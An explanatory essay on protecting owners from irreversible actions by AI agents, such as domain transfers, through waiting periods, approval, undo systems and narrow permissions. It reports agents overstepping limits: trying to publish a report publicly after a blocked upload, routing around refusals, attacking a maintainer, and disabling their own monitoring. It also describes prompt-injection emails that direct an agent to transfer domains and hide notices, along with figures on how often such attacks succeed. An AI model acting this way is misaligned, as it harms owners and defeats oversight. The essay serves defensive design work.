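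Software that checks one step at a time can also miss violations that arise from a combination of steps. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), an agent broke an overall policy on consent in 22 of 60 runs, although every step was permitted. A program that checked the steps in combination prevented all of these breaches. But some breaches appear only when two runs are compared, and a program that checks each run by itself cannot find them.

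So when the architecture firm's agent asks to transfer the main domain, registrar A should name the domain in its notice and explain that the registrant's email address changed on Monday, that the approval came from the new address, and that registrar A will not be able to reverse the transfer by itself. Singapore's 24-hour hold on large payments is similar in that it depends on the total leaving the account in a day, not just the latest payment.

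### When the agent has to stop and wait

Waiting periods also disrupt an agent's work more than a person's. A person who requests a domain transfer expects to do something else for a few days. An agent might finish the rest of the job in ten minutes and then have to wait for the transfer. If a job has four irreversible steps, each depending on the one before, and each step has a three-day wait, the waits add up to 12 days.

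Some of this delay is avoidable. In the system *Right to History* describes, only the held action stops, and the agent can continue with anything that does not need a hold. Actions that do not depend on each other can also wait at the same time, so 40 separate domain transfers need three days instead of 120.

When steps depend on each other, the agent can prepare everything reversible first and leave the irreversible part until last. *Cordon* (2026) treats all of an agent's steps in a task as a single transaction and checks the combined result before any irreversible part takes effect. With one wait at the end, the four-step job would take three days. This works only if the steps can be prepared without being completed, which often requires several services to cooperate.

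A stuck agent may also try something worse. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that looked for another route when refused, and one participant could not tell whether the agent was still staying within the intended limit. Anthropic describes a case in its own offices where an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. An agent might do the same while a request is pending, which is another reason to apply the wait to every route.

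### Limits on irreversible requests

The most direct way to protect the owner's attention is to limit how many irreversible requests an account can make in a day. If the firm's founder can read ten notices a day properly, registrar A could accept ten requests a day and queue the rest. The limit also reduces the damage if the founder misses every notice.

The limit should count the things an action affects, not the commands an agent sends. In another case at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill the processes in roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of programs running on shared servers) as part of one operation, which a limit of ten commands would have allowed.

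ICANN's new 30-day lock after a transfer limits how often a single domain can move, but not how many domains someone can transfer at once. A thief who takes over an account with 40 domains could request all 40 transfers on the same day.

With these limits, a firm that really is moving 40 domains would need four days just to submit the requests. An attacker could also use up the daily allowance and force the owner's own requests to queue, but that is much better than losing the domains. In *Right to History*, an agent loses a fifth of the resources reserved for an action if a person rejects it or nobody answers in time. The deduction is meant to cover the resources used in processing, but it would also slightly discourage an agent from submitting requests that nobody is likely to approve.

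### One notice for many requests

A firm moving 40 domains has made one decision, so it should normally get one notice. ICANN's new rules let a registrar send a single notice when the same registrant's details change on many domains, or when many domains are transferred at the same time. If a change of details affects too many domains to list, such as 1,000, GNSO lets the registrar send a link to the list instead.

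There is some evidence that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to its parts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. People can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference does suggest that they read plans.

An owner can miss one bad request among many good ones. Someone who expects to move 40 domains may glance at the notice, think it looks right, and never open the link, even if the list includes a 41st domain that was supposed to stay. The notice should therefore give the total and name anything unusual, as in "41 domains will move to registrar B, including the one you use for email." The owner should be able to stop a single transfer without cancelling the others.

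The registrar also has to close the list when it sends the notice. If the agent adds a domain on Wednesday, that domain needs a new notice and its own three-day wait. Otherwise an attacker could wait for a large, legitimate batch and add a domain just before the deadline.

### Longer waits for larger volumes

A service could also lengthen the wait when requests pile up. Whether this helps depends on how the backlog affects owners. If they still read every notice but take longer to reach the bad one, the best wait in the model rises from 5.5 hours when the average time to notice is one hour to about 22 hours when it is six hours, and to 3.2 days when it is two days.

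But if the owner responds to too many notices by ignoring them all, a longer wait doesn't help. Fewer owners notice, and the best wait in the model gets shorter. A registrar would struggle to tell an owner who reads slowly from one who has stopped reading, since neither replies. It could ask the owner to confirm that a batch notice has arrived, or stop accepting further requests until someone responds. Beyond a certain volume, either is better than a wait that keeps growing.

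A rule based on volume also doesn't stop a patient attacker who makes one request a week. It helps mainly against sudden bursts, which a malfunctioning agent or a hurried thief is likely to produce.

### Can another program do the reviewing?

A program does not get tired, and it can examine a request within seconds. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer in Claude Code's "auto mode" blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%. The testers blocked only six commands that the program allowed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943 of the 1,053 commands.

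An earlier test gave a much worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave the agent tasks in which it could easily go too far, such as cancelling a user's old computing job when other people had jobs with similar names. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81%, partly because it did not examine edits to files inside the project, and agents often made their changes that way. But it also allowed 70% of the unsafe actions that it did examine.

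Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. In tests with attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. But the type of task probably explains more of the gap between the two results than this improvement does. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous, while Ji and colleagues chose actions that were wrong only because of what the user had meant.

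Requests to registrar A are mostly of the second type. More computing power would not help the registrar learn what the firm intended. An automated reviewer could still detect that the new address is in a country where the firm has no customers, or that the agent has never made such a request before. It would be most useful for deciding when to phone the founder about a request.

The reviewer also needs the right powers. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a paper on how blockchain projects make decisions, covers who can cancel a queued action and who can speed it up. A sensible rule for registrar A would let the reviewing program pause or lengthen a wait but not shorten it. Its mistakes would then delay some honest customers but could not take away the founder's chance to object.

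### Why more reviewers may not help

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that adding more automated reviewers would catch what one misses. The study compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

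The teams usually chose less safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. The same model's gap was only 3 points on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation.

The researchers attribute much of the difference on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it was harming patients, or fix it when they did. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. The explanation fitted the recommender task less well.

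The most effective change was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. On the recommender, it did so for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat.

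These teams were building software, not checking account changes, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. But a registrar could easily create the same problem by having one agent check the credential, another look for fraud and a third check ICANN's rules. Each might approve its own part of a transfer that makes no sense as a whole. It would be better to make one reviewer responsible for the entire request, with the power to pause it.

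### Do only machine-speed checks work?

Some security companies argue that human review is the wrong tool for irreversible actions. Obsidian Security's *Stop Destructive and Irreversible Agent Actions* (2026) points out that an agent can choose a destructive command and run it within a second, so an alert arrives after the data is gone. Its advice for irreversible actions is to enforce fixed rules that block the command before it runs, and "not wait on a human". One such rule would stop any agent using a shared account from deleting a database table.

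Obsidian Security sells software of this kind, but its criticism of alerts is correct. An alert would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was gone in nine seconds. With a waiting period, the service sends the notice before the irreversible step. However quickly the agent submits its request on Monday, registrar A does not complete the transfer until Thursday. The wait slows only this last step, which gives a person time to respond.

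Fixed rules also can't replace the owner's judgement when an action is sometimes wanted, such as deleting an old table or moving a domain. If a rule blocks every such request, someone has to make exceptions, and the service has to decide how to check them. Obsidian Security itself recommends human approval for some serious actions, such as large purchase orders and giving outsiders access. It advises sending those requests to a named person, since nobody may feel responsible for a shared inbox, and refusing them if that person doesn't answer in time.

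Waits therefore suit actions that only some customers want. If no customer would want an action, a rule can block it immediately, and the owner doesn't have to read about it.

The objection is harder to answer for steps that the service does not delay. A hijacked agent can still copy the firm's files elsewhere at full speed while its transfer request is pending. The founder can save the domain by cancelling the transfer on Wednesday, but the attacker will still have the files.

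## What if the agent is the compromised party?

A waiting period can still protect an owner whose agent is compromised, but only if the agent has no control over it. The service has to warn the owner through a separate channel, refuse any waiver that comes from the agent's credential, and suspend that credential when the owner objects. ICANN's 60-day lock falls short of this because, at some registrars, anyone who can log in to the account can waive the lock and then change the owner's details.

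ICANN wrote the lock for a dispute between an owner and a thief, with the registrar in the middle. An AI agent does not fit neatly into either role, because it works for the owner with the owner's credentials but may be carrying out someone else's instructions.

### Four sources of a bad request

Suppose the architecture firm's agent can log in to registrar A and reads the founder's mailbox. Registrar A sends its notices to that mailbox and accepts a waiver from anyone logged in. A bad request could then come from any of four sources.

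| Source of the request | Who receives the notice | Who can waive the wait | Who can object | Does the wait help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider with stolen credentials | The founder and the agent, and also the thief if the mailbox password is among them | The thief | The founder | Yes, unless the thief waives it or deletes the notice |
| An agent steered by prompt injection | The agent, and the founder if the agent leaves the message alone | The agent, on the attacker's instructions | The founder | Not if the injected text deals with the waiver or the notice |
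| An agent that has misunderstood | The agent and the founder | The agent, to finish sooner | The founder | Usually, because nobody is trying to defeat it |
| An agent pursuing aims its owner did not give it | The agent, and the founder if the agent leaves the message alone | The agent | The founder | Not if the agent waives it or hides the notice |

An honest agent helps defend against an outsider because it can check the mailbox constantly and alert the founder to an unexpected notice within a minute. Registrar A should therefore keep sending notices to the mailbox as well as to a channel the agent cannot read.

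An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need a password. A supplier's email could contain instructions for the agent to move the domain and archive anything registrar A sends about it. Changing the passwords afterwards would not help much, because the founder would give the new ones to the same agent, which might read the same email again.

An agent that has misunderstood its task, like the one at PocketOS, has no reason to hide the notice, but it has no reason to pass it on either, since it thinks the step is correct. It may also waive the waiting period in good faith. DreamHost's *ICANN Transfer Policy*, a web-hosting company's help page, tells customers who want to change their contact details before a transfer that they must opt out of the 60-day lock. An agent that followed those instructions would switch off the protection.

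Clear cases of agents with aims of their own are harder to find, because the reason for an agent's behaviour is rarely certain. Anthropic (2026) points to the MJ Rathbun incident, which involved an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions for personal use. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected the agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. A waiting period at a registrar or a bank would have made no difference, because websites do not normally delay publication.

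In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An owner should therefore not depend on the agent, or on software it can edit, to deliver a warning.

Registrar A cannot tell which of the four sources a request comes from, so it has to assume that the agent will use every waiver and hide every notice it can. The source matters more after an objection, because it determines the fix. The founder has to replace a stolen password or give clearer instructions to an agent that misunderstood. A hijacked agent should not restart until someone has found the text that misled it.

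### How often does prompt injection succeed?

The success rate depends heavily on what the agent is doing and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document dated 5 February 2026 that describes tests of the model. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the agent clicked through a graphical interface as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

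If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight attempts. The actual rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that some attacks worked quickly and others almost never did. An agent that manages domains through registrar A's website is closer to the graphical test than to the coding one. An attacker who can email the firm every day also gets many attempts, so the single-attempt rate understates the risk.

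Anthropic has since released newer models. In June 2026, it reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. But Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests.

These rates come from deliberate attacks, so they do not measure what share of registrar A's requests would be malicious. But even a low success rate matters when an attacker can easily reach many agents. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, sending it to 10,000 agents would hijack about ten of them.

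### Why ICANN dropped the double confirmation

ICANN's reviewers faced a similar problem with human account owners. Recommendation 26.3 in the GNSO's final report drops the double confirmation because a thief who can read the owner's email can also answer the confirmation request. The working group added that confirmation is "not the first line of defense".

The argument is right about email, but a confirmation by phone, which ICANN already suggests, would still work if an attacker had broken into the mailbox. The group discussed stronger protection, including multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. But it decided that registrars' businesses vary too much for a single rule, so it didn't require a better check to replace the weak one it removed.

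GNSO's other reason was that, if confirmation was necessary, a registrar could infer it from the registrant's act of updating the data. Applying this reasoning to agents would be dangerous because it assumes that the registrant made the update, which is in doubt after a theft. A service would make the same mistake if it treated an agent's valid credential as proof of the owner's consent.

Recommendation 33 requests a study of new remedies in response to thefts in which the thief follows every step the policy requires. ICANN's transfer dispute procedure covers only policy violations, so it may offer the victim no remedy.

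A request from a hijacked agent can pass all of Registrar A's rules, because the credential is genuine and the agent has permission to use it. The founder, who knows what the firm wanted, may be the only person who can recognise the problem.

### The designated agent

The current rules also let a designated agent confirm a change if the registrant has explicitly authorised the agent to do so. According to GNSO, the role was critical to the early survival of wholesale registrars, which regularly deal with resellers acting for registrants. Registrars and resellers also used the role to avoid asking their customers for confirmation.

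In *New Transfer Policy*, the wholesaler OpenSRS called the 2016 rules a disservice to registrants and explained how it would reduce their effect. When a reseller submitted a change, OpenSRS checked whether the new registrant, and then the old one, had accepted Tucows, the company behind OpenSRS, as designated agent. It automatically approved the change on behalf of each registrant who had. If both had accepted Tucows, the change went through without anyone asking either of them.

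Other companies, including DreamHost, put the appointment in their terms of service. The terms that iDotz.Net quotes in *Contact Updates* authorise the company to approve "each" change of registrant. At ZoneEdit, the email asking a new registrant to approve one change also appointed the company for all future changes.

OpenSRS's *Transfer Policy changes* reports that some customers forgot they had agreed to appoint a designated agent and could not understand why no approval email had arrived. Others discovered that their agent had approved a change without waiving the 60-day lock, which then blocked a transfer they were planning.

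Those complaints cast some doubt on the working group's claim that designated agents commonly waived the lock, leaving it with little or no value. OpenSRS describes customers annoyed that the lock still applied, and *Contact Updates* says iDotz.Net applies it automatically. The group gave no figures for how many registrars waived the lock, so the lock may have protected more domains than the group believed.

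The extent of a designated agent's power was also unclear. The working group's charter included the question of whether authority to approve a change also covered requesting one without the registrant. A company with both powers could request a change and approve it alone. The GNSO never had to answer the question, because recommendation 26.1 abolishes the role along with the confirmations it was meant to provide.

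The new policy introduces a "designated representative", someone the registrant explicitly authorises to obtain a transfer code. In a dispute, the registrant's authority overrides the representative's. This rule is sensible for AI agents too, but it helps only if the registrar can reach the registrant without going through the agent.

### An agent with the login and the mailbox

A registrar acting as designated agent was at least a separate company, and it still had to notify the customer. An AI agent with access to both the account and the owner's mailbox can request a change, approve it, and receive the notice meant for the owner.

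| Step under the present rules | Registrar is the designated agent | AI agent has the login and the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Request the change | The customer | The AI agent |
| Confirm for the old registrant | The registrar, automatically | The AI agent, by answering an email |
| Confirm for the new registrant | The registrar, automatically | The AI agent, if it can also read the new address |
| Waive the lock, where the registrar allows it | The customer, or the registrar on the customer's behalf | The AI agent |
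| Read the notice to the old registrant | The customer | The AI agent, and perhaps nobody else |

Registrar A's records would contain two confirmations, a waiver and two delivered notices, all involving the correct addresses. Nobody reading them could tell that the founder had taken no part.

At some registrars, the agent can waive the lock without access to the mailbox. DreamHost lets customers waive it on the page where they edit their contact details. DreamHost also approves the contact change itself, as the customer's designated agent, and the change takes effect immediately. Someone with only the login can therefore change the details and waive the lock for every domain in the account in one visit. The owner's main protection is then the message sent to the old address, which an agent that also controls the mailbox can delete.

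The founder may not want to remove the agent's access to the mailbox, since handling email could be much of the reason for having an agent. Registrar A then has to find another way to reach the founder.

### Conditions for an independent wait

Registrar A should send the notice to a contact that was on file before the request, or the agent could supply its own. The agent could still get around this rule by replacing the founder's phone number on Monday and requesting a transfer on Tuesday. Registrar A should therefore apply a waiting period to the new number too, notify the old one, and keep using the old one until that period ends. ICANN's new rules leave a gap here, because GNSO allows registrars to send a notice about a changed phone number but does not require it.

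The agent must not be able to reach the channel with any of its credentials, including those it didn't use to make the request. Registrar A cannot know everything the founder has let the agent use. The agent may be able to read even a text message if the founder's phone copies messages to a computer that the agent operates. Notifying a second person as well, such as the office manager, would be safer if the agent has no access to that person's phone.

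Registrar A should also write the notice from its own records and leave out any explanation from the agent. A hijacked agent could tell the founder to ignore an upcoming message about routine maintenance. If the notice reads "your main domain will leave registrar A on Thursday", the founder has a reason to doubt what the agent said.

The system must not let the credential that made the request, or any credential the agent can create with it, waive or shorten the wait, turn off the notice, or withdraw an objection. Otherwise the agent could issue itself a new key and use that to approve the first request. A founder in a hurry can waive the wait through the separate channel used for the notice.

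An objection should also suspend the credential. Suppose the founder has a 90% chance of noticing each bad request, independently of the others. If an objection cancels only one request, an attacker can keep trying, and after 20 requests there is an 88% chance that the founder has missed at least one. If the first objection suspends the credential and cancels its other pending requests, the attacker's chance of success is at most 10%, which is the chance that the founder misses a single request.

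Suspension is a nuisance when the agent has merely misunderstood, because its routine work at registrar A stops too. Registrar A could suspend only the agent's power to request irreversible actions, but a hijacked agent could then keep copying data or changing settings. Full suspension is safer, provided the founder can lift it quickly by phone and the agent cannot.

A waiting period should never apply when the founder withdraws the agent's access. Registrar A should act immediately and give the agent no right to object.

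### Does ICANN's waiver meet these conditions?

The waiver fails because ICANN lets registrars offer it, before the change, to anyone who can pass their checks. The rest of the procedure meets some of the conditions.

| Condition | Rules now in force | Rules the Board has adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The notice goes to a contact already on file | Yes, to the old registrant | Yes, to the old address if the email address changes, unless the owner has opted out |
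| The notice uses a separate channel | Optional | Optional |
| The requesting credential cannot waive the wait | Not guaranteed | There is no wait after a change of registrant |
| The requesting credential cannot turn off the notice | Yes, because the notice is compulsory | Not guaranteed, although the registrar must validate the request |
| An objection suspends the credential | Not required | Not required |

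GNSO noted briefly that the lock stops a hijacker's transfer only if the hijacker has not already opted out. How easy it is to opt out depends on the registrar. At DreamHost, the account login is enough. OpenSRS offers the opt-out by email, which stops a thief who has only the login from opting out, but not an AI agent that also reads the mailbox.

ICANN could have fixed the waiver by having it take effect a week after the request and requiring the registrar to phone the owner in the meantime. An honest customer who planned ahead would wait seven days instead of 60, and the victim of a theft would have a week to object. Delaying the waiver would not work for registrar A's three-day wait, because a waiver that takes three days saves no time. With a wait that short, the registrar would need to handle waivers through a separate channel or not offer them.

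### Thieves can object too

A thief can also exploit the right to object, which is meant to protect the owner. Suppose a thief replaced the founder's email address two months ago and nobody noticed. The founder now asks registrar A to restore the old one. If the registrar treats this as an ordinary change of address, it sends the notice to the thief, who objects. The objection suspends the founder's credential and locks the founder out.

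ICANN's transfer rules have a similar weakness. They let the registrant object to a particular transfer or to all transfers indefinitely. After a theft, the registrant on record may be the thief, who could use that right to block any transfer of the domain.

Registrar A could give priority to the contact that has been on file longest. It would keep old addresses for perhaps a year and let an objection from the founder's old address outrank one from the thief's. But if the firm had sold the domain, the older address would belong to the seller. An objection should therefore freeze the domain rather than give it to the person who objects.

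ICANN considered a stronger remedy after the panix.com theft. Some members of the ICANN working group that reported in 2011 suggested that a registrar's report of a hijacking should immediately restore the domain to its earlier state and block further changes until someone had decided whether the transfer was legitimate. This led to a proposal called the Expedited Transfer Reverse Procedure. The group dropped it after public comments, partly because registrars or registries would have had to judge claims of theft quickly, which left it "open to gaming". For example, a dishonest seller could have taken a buyer's money, reported a hijacking and got the domain back.

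A freeze gives such a seller less to gain, since the buyer keeps the domain. But a former business partner could still hold up a sale for months by objecting repeatedly. Registrar A should accept the first objection without proof, because the owner may have only hours to act, and ask for evidence before imposing another freeze.

An earlier ICANN working group decided against letting registrants file transfer disputes themselves, partly because it feared abusive filings. It also noted that registrars usually hold the relevant evidence. The GNSO now wants to study a narrower procedure in which a registrant would pay a fee and submit documents, and a neutral panellist would decide. A fee is a reasonable deterrent in a formal dispute, but a bad idea for a first objection.

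### Emergency calls at night

Registrars have reportedly abused ICANN's emergency contact. If the new registrar doesn't answer an emergency message within four hours, the old registrar can have the transfer reversed. Registrars in the GNSO group said they had seen old registrars send these messages in the middle of the night or during a holiday in the new registrar's country, expecting the new registrar to miss the deadline. Nobody knows how often this happened.

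The group that created the contact had foreseen abuse. Its 2011 report recommended that registrars send and answer emergency messages through an ICANN system, with time-stamped copies to ICANN and the registry. The later group discussed a central record again but decided against it. Members thought registrars used the contact too rarely to justify the cost, and some worried that a single system could fail during an emergency.

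Without such a record, the main evidence is complaints. ICANN's compliance department confirmed five cases between September 2020 and December 2022. In all five, the new registrar had missed the four-hour deadline and the companies were in different time zones. This pattern could result from deliberate calls at night or from honest emergencies between distant companies. The registries that had to reverse the transfers were also in a poor position to judge, because they were not part of the exchange.

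The GNSO considered separate rules for companies in distant time zones and a milder penalty than reversal, but its members could not agree on either. They chose a 24-hour deadline for everyone, the same limit registrars already have for a first response to reports of illegal activity. An email will have to accompany any emergency phone call, and the 24 hours will start when the old registrar sends the email. After the first response, the new registrar will have to report what it has done at least every 72 hours. These rules will apply once ICANN puts the new policy into effect.

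The longer deadline makes an ambush less likely to succeed, but a real victim may have to wait a day for the first answer, which is a long time for a company whose email has stopped working.

A hijacked agent could exploit the founder's absence in the same way. If it submits a transfer request at 6 p.m. on the Friday before a Monday holiday, a three-day wait ends on Monday evening, before the office reopens. Registrar A should count the wait in working days, as British banks do when they hold a suspicious payment, so that the founder has time at work to see the notice and object.

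## When is a wait better than approval, undo or narrower permissions?

A wait is better when an action is irreversible, owners often have good reason to want it, and a few days' delay does little harm. Prior approval is safer when one mistake could be ruinous, because the action stays blocked until somebody approves it. If the service can fully restore the old state, undo is less trouble than either. If the agent never needs a power, the owner should not grant it. A wait is useless once information has leaked, and it does harm if it delays an emergency repair.

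### What can the owner recover?

The table lists five actions the architecture firm's agent might take, sorted by what the firm could recover afterwards. A recovery email is the address where a service sends password resets.

| Group | Action | What the firm can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reversible | Editing a setting, such as the language of invoices | The old setting, at any time |
| Reversible for a limited time | Deleting stored data that the host keeps for another 48 hours | All the data, until the host erases its copy |
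| Reversible for a limited time | Changing the recovery email | The old address, until somebody uses the new one to take over the account |
| Repairable at a cost | Sending money | Perhaps a refund, after some effort |
| Irreversible | Publishing a secret, such as a client's building plans | Nothing, because readers can keep copies |

Which group an action belongs to depends partly on the circumstances. Deleting data is irreversible if the host keeps no copy. A regular supplier will usually return a mistaken payment, but a thief won't. If the agent publishes a password, the firm can make it useless by changing it, but the firm cannot make a client's plans secret again once the agent has published them.

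The host erases its copy on a schedule, so the firm knows how long it has to retrieve it. But an intruder who controls the new recovery email can lock the firm out within minutes by resetting the password, unless resets still go to the old address.

A delay before an action takes effect can make the action safer, since the founder can cancel even a domain transfer until the wait ends.

### Formal classes of reversibility

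Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define similar groups formally. They wanted to know how cheaply an agent can change course when a user revises the instructions partway through a task. They assign each action to one of four classes, according to its effect on the outside world:

- An idempotent action leaves the world unchanged, so there is nothing to undo. Their examples include reading a file and querying a database.
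- A reversible action has an exact inverse. An agent that has created a file can delete it.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a later step can make the result acceptable, such as sending a correction after an email or cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- An irreversible action has no remedy at a reasonable cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

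If an agent has already taken an action that conflicts with new instructions, it can sometimes compensate for the action, but someone is left worse off. If the action is irreversible, the agent cannot fully follow the new instructions. A more capable model would not change this, because it could not unsend an email either. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change the tools or the order of work, for example by postponing irreversible steps, as a waiting period does.

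The four classes are too coarse for account actions. They have no time limits, so they don't cover a deletion that can be undone only for a few days. They do not distinguish a $20 payment from a $200,000 one. They also depend on whether an action can be reversed, regardless of who can reverse it. Registrar A can restore the founder's old address, but the agent may be unable to.

The most serious gap is that a database query can cause irreversible harm without changing the database. If it gives a client's file to a hijacked agent, the firm cannot undo the disclosure. The formula for the idempotent class is also looser than its description, because it requires only that doing an action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Changing the recovery email to a thief's address meets that test, even though a single change is enough to lose the account.

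*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) uses a finer scale with five tiers. One covers actions that are reversible only while a stated condition holds, and another covers effects outside the system. The software looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it, and scores the result from 0 to 1. A sequence of steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The software refuses anything below 0.8. For example, if undoing a step would leave a loss that the rules weight at 0.3, the step scores at most 0.7 and is refused.

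This scale can handle time limits and, to some extent, amounts. But a person has to write the rules for every tool, and the software checks only actions that change something, so it also misses actions that only read data.

Refusing every action without a good undo can also block work that customers want. Kang and colleagues tested software that enforces such a rule, using six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the two strongest scored lower. On the shop tasks, five of the six did worse. The scores do not directly measure how much harm the software prevented, but they suggest that a strict rule blocks a lot of wanted work. With a wait, that work would still get done, but later.

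### The case for prior approval

Prior approval blocks an action until a person says yes, so an unanswered request does not go through. Suppose the founder reads 60% of registrar A's messages within three days and judges all of those correctly. A three-day wait would stop 60% of the bad requests. Approval would stop all of them, because the founder would never answer the other 40%. But approval would also hold up 40% of the good requests.

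An unanswered approval request can do serious harm. If the agent asks to pay for the renewal of the firm's main domain while the founder is on holiday, the registration could expire before the founder replies. With a waiting period instead, the payment would go through.

Approval also loses its advantage if the founder says yes without reading, as people often do with coding agents. A bad action then happens immediately, whereas a wait would have left three days for somebody to notice. For a very large payment, the firm could require approval followed by a short wait.

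AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends pausing agents only where a person's judgement would change the outcome, and warns that reviewing everything leads to "rubber-stamp approvals". Its baseline lets agents read data without approval, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and calls for stricter approval of payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Even this could require too many reviews for a busy agent, since low-risk changes might make up most of its requests.

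If nobody answers in time, AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or using a safe default, usually blocking the action. In the renewal example, the office manager could approve the payment. A small firm may not have a second person who understands the request, in which case a wait is more practical.

AWS also wants fixed rules, rather than a language model, to decide which requests need approval. A model that has read the same untrusted text as the agent could be misled in the same way and classify a dangerous request as harmless. For the same reason, fixed rules should decide which requests have to wait.

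Owners can receive fewer requests by approving a pattern once. AWS would limit each standing approval to a specific command, resource or form of request, and let the owner revoke it. Riskier actions would need regular reconfirmation or would not qualify for standing approval. iDotz.Net's terms, in which customers authorise it to approve "each" change of registrant, are far too broad by this standard.

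### The case for undo

Undo systems let the agent work at full speed and reverse the result if something goes wrong. Many build on the saga, a database technique from 1987 that breaks a long job into small steps and pairs each with a compensating operation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the technique to agents, which requires finding a compensating operation for each tool operation.

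Compensation doesn't help when a step can't be reversed. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 messages that should not have gone out, for example because another step had failed or the agent's information was out of date. All 500 went out with no protection, and 400 still went out with compensation alone.

Atomix, the researchers' own system, held each message until the rest of the task was ready to become final. It sent none of the 500 invalid messages and all 500 in a matching valid set. Two older techniques did equally well but needed more custom code for each tool. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the messages, Atomix did not hold them and 300 went out. A waiting period would fail in the same way if registrar A classified a transfer as a routine edit.

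*Cordon*, the system that treats a task as a single transaction, adds a check of how the steps fit together:

1. The agent's file changes go into a shadow copy. The agent can read and build on them, but the real files stay as they were.
2. Messages and other actions that affect outsiders go into an outbox.
3. The software records which earlier results each later step used.
4. Before anything becomes final, the software checks the changes, the outbox and the agent's permissions together.
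5. If the task passes, the software updates the real files and releases the outbox. If it fails, the software discards both.

In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the technical team. Each step is normal, but the summary may expose the key to people who should not have it. The record from step 3 connects the message to the log, even if the agent has reworded everything in between.

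The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An ordinary agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 of these actions, detected five only after they had happened, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. This is good evidence that checking the combined result catches problems that separate checks miss. But the researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon addresses, so the perfect score probably overstates how well it would do against an attacker who had studied it.

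Cordon undid file changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring files with the version-control program Git, a common alternative, left a median of 73 differences and failed all 15. On the 45 risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 seconds to 31.4 when the test approved every request, and fell to 23.6 when it rejected risky requests, because those tasks ended sooner. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

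Both systems hold irreversible actions, so they resemble a waiting period more than the word "undo" suggests. Cordon releases an action after a successful check, sometimes with a person's approval, whereas a waiting period ends at its deadline. An automatic check does not need the owner's attention, but a hijacked agent's transfer request could pass it as easily as it could pass registrar A's own rules. Mohammadi and colleagues, for example, leave any judgement about the meaning of a task to a separate check.

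Both systems also cover only actions that pass through their software, so the PocketOS agent could have bypassed them. If a task has two irreversible steps, the first can succeed and the second fail, leaving the task half done.

Undo is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. Undo is difficult partly because an agent does not own the outside systems it changes.

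If the owner objects, the agent may not have to discard all its work. Zhai and colleagues changed the instructions partway through simulated tasks such as planning an event, then compared two ways of recovering. Going back to just before the earliest conflicting step discarded 0.8 steps on average, while starting again from the beginning discarded 11.4. The results were about equally good, with scores of 3.07 out of 5 for going back and 3.17 for starting again. Agents that had the final instructions from the start scored 3.79, so both methods were still worse than knowing beforehand what the user wanted.

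### The case for narrow permissions

The surest protection is to withhold the agent's power to do the damage. Narrow permissions don't delay permitted work, need no monitoring, and still hold when an attacker controls the agent.

The firm could let its agent move three named domains to the firm's own account at registrar B before the end of the month. A hijacker could not use that permission to move the main domain to a different account. *Cordon* similarly requires an agent's authority to stay within the task's purpose, resources, recipients, capabilities and time, and ties each approval to one action, one recipient and one period.

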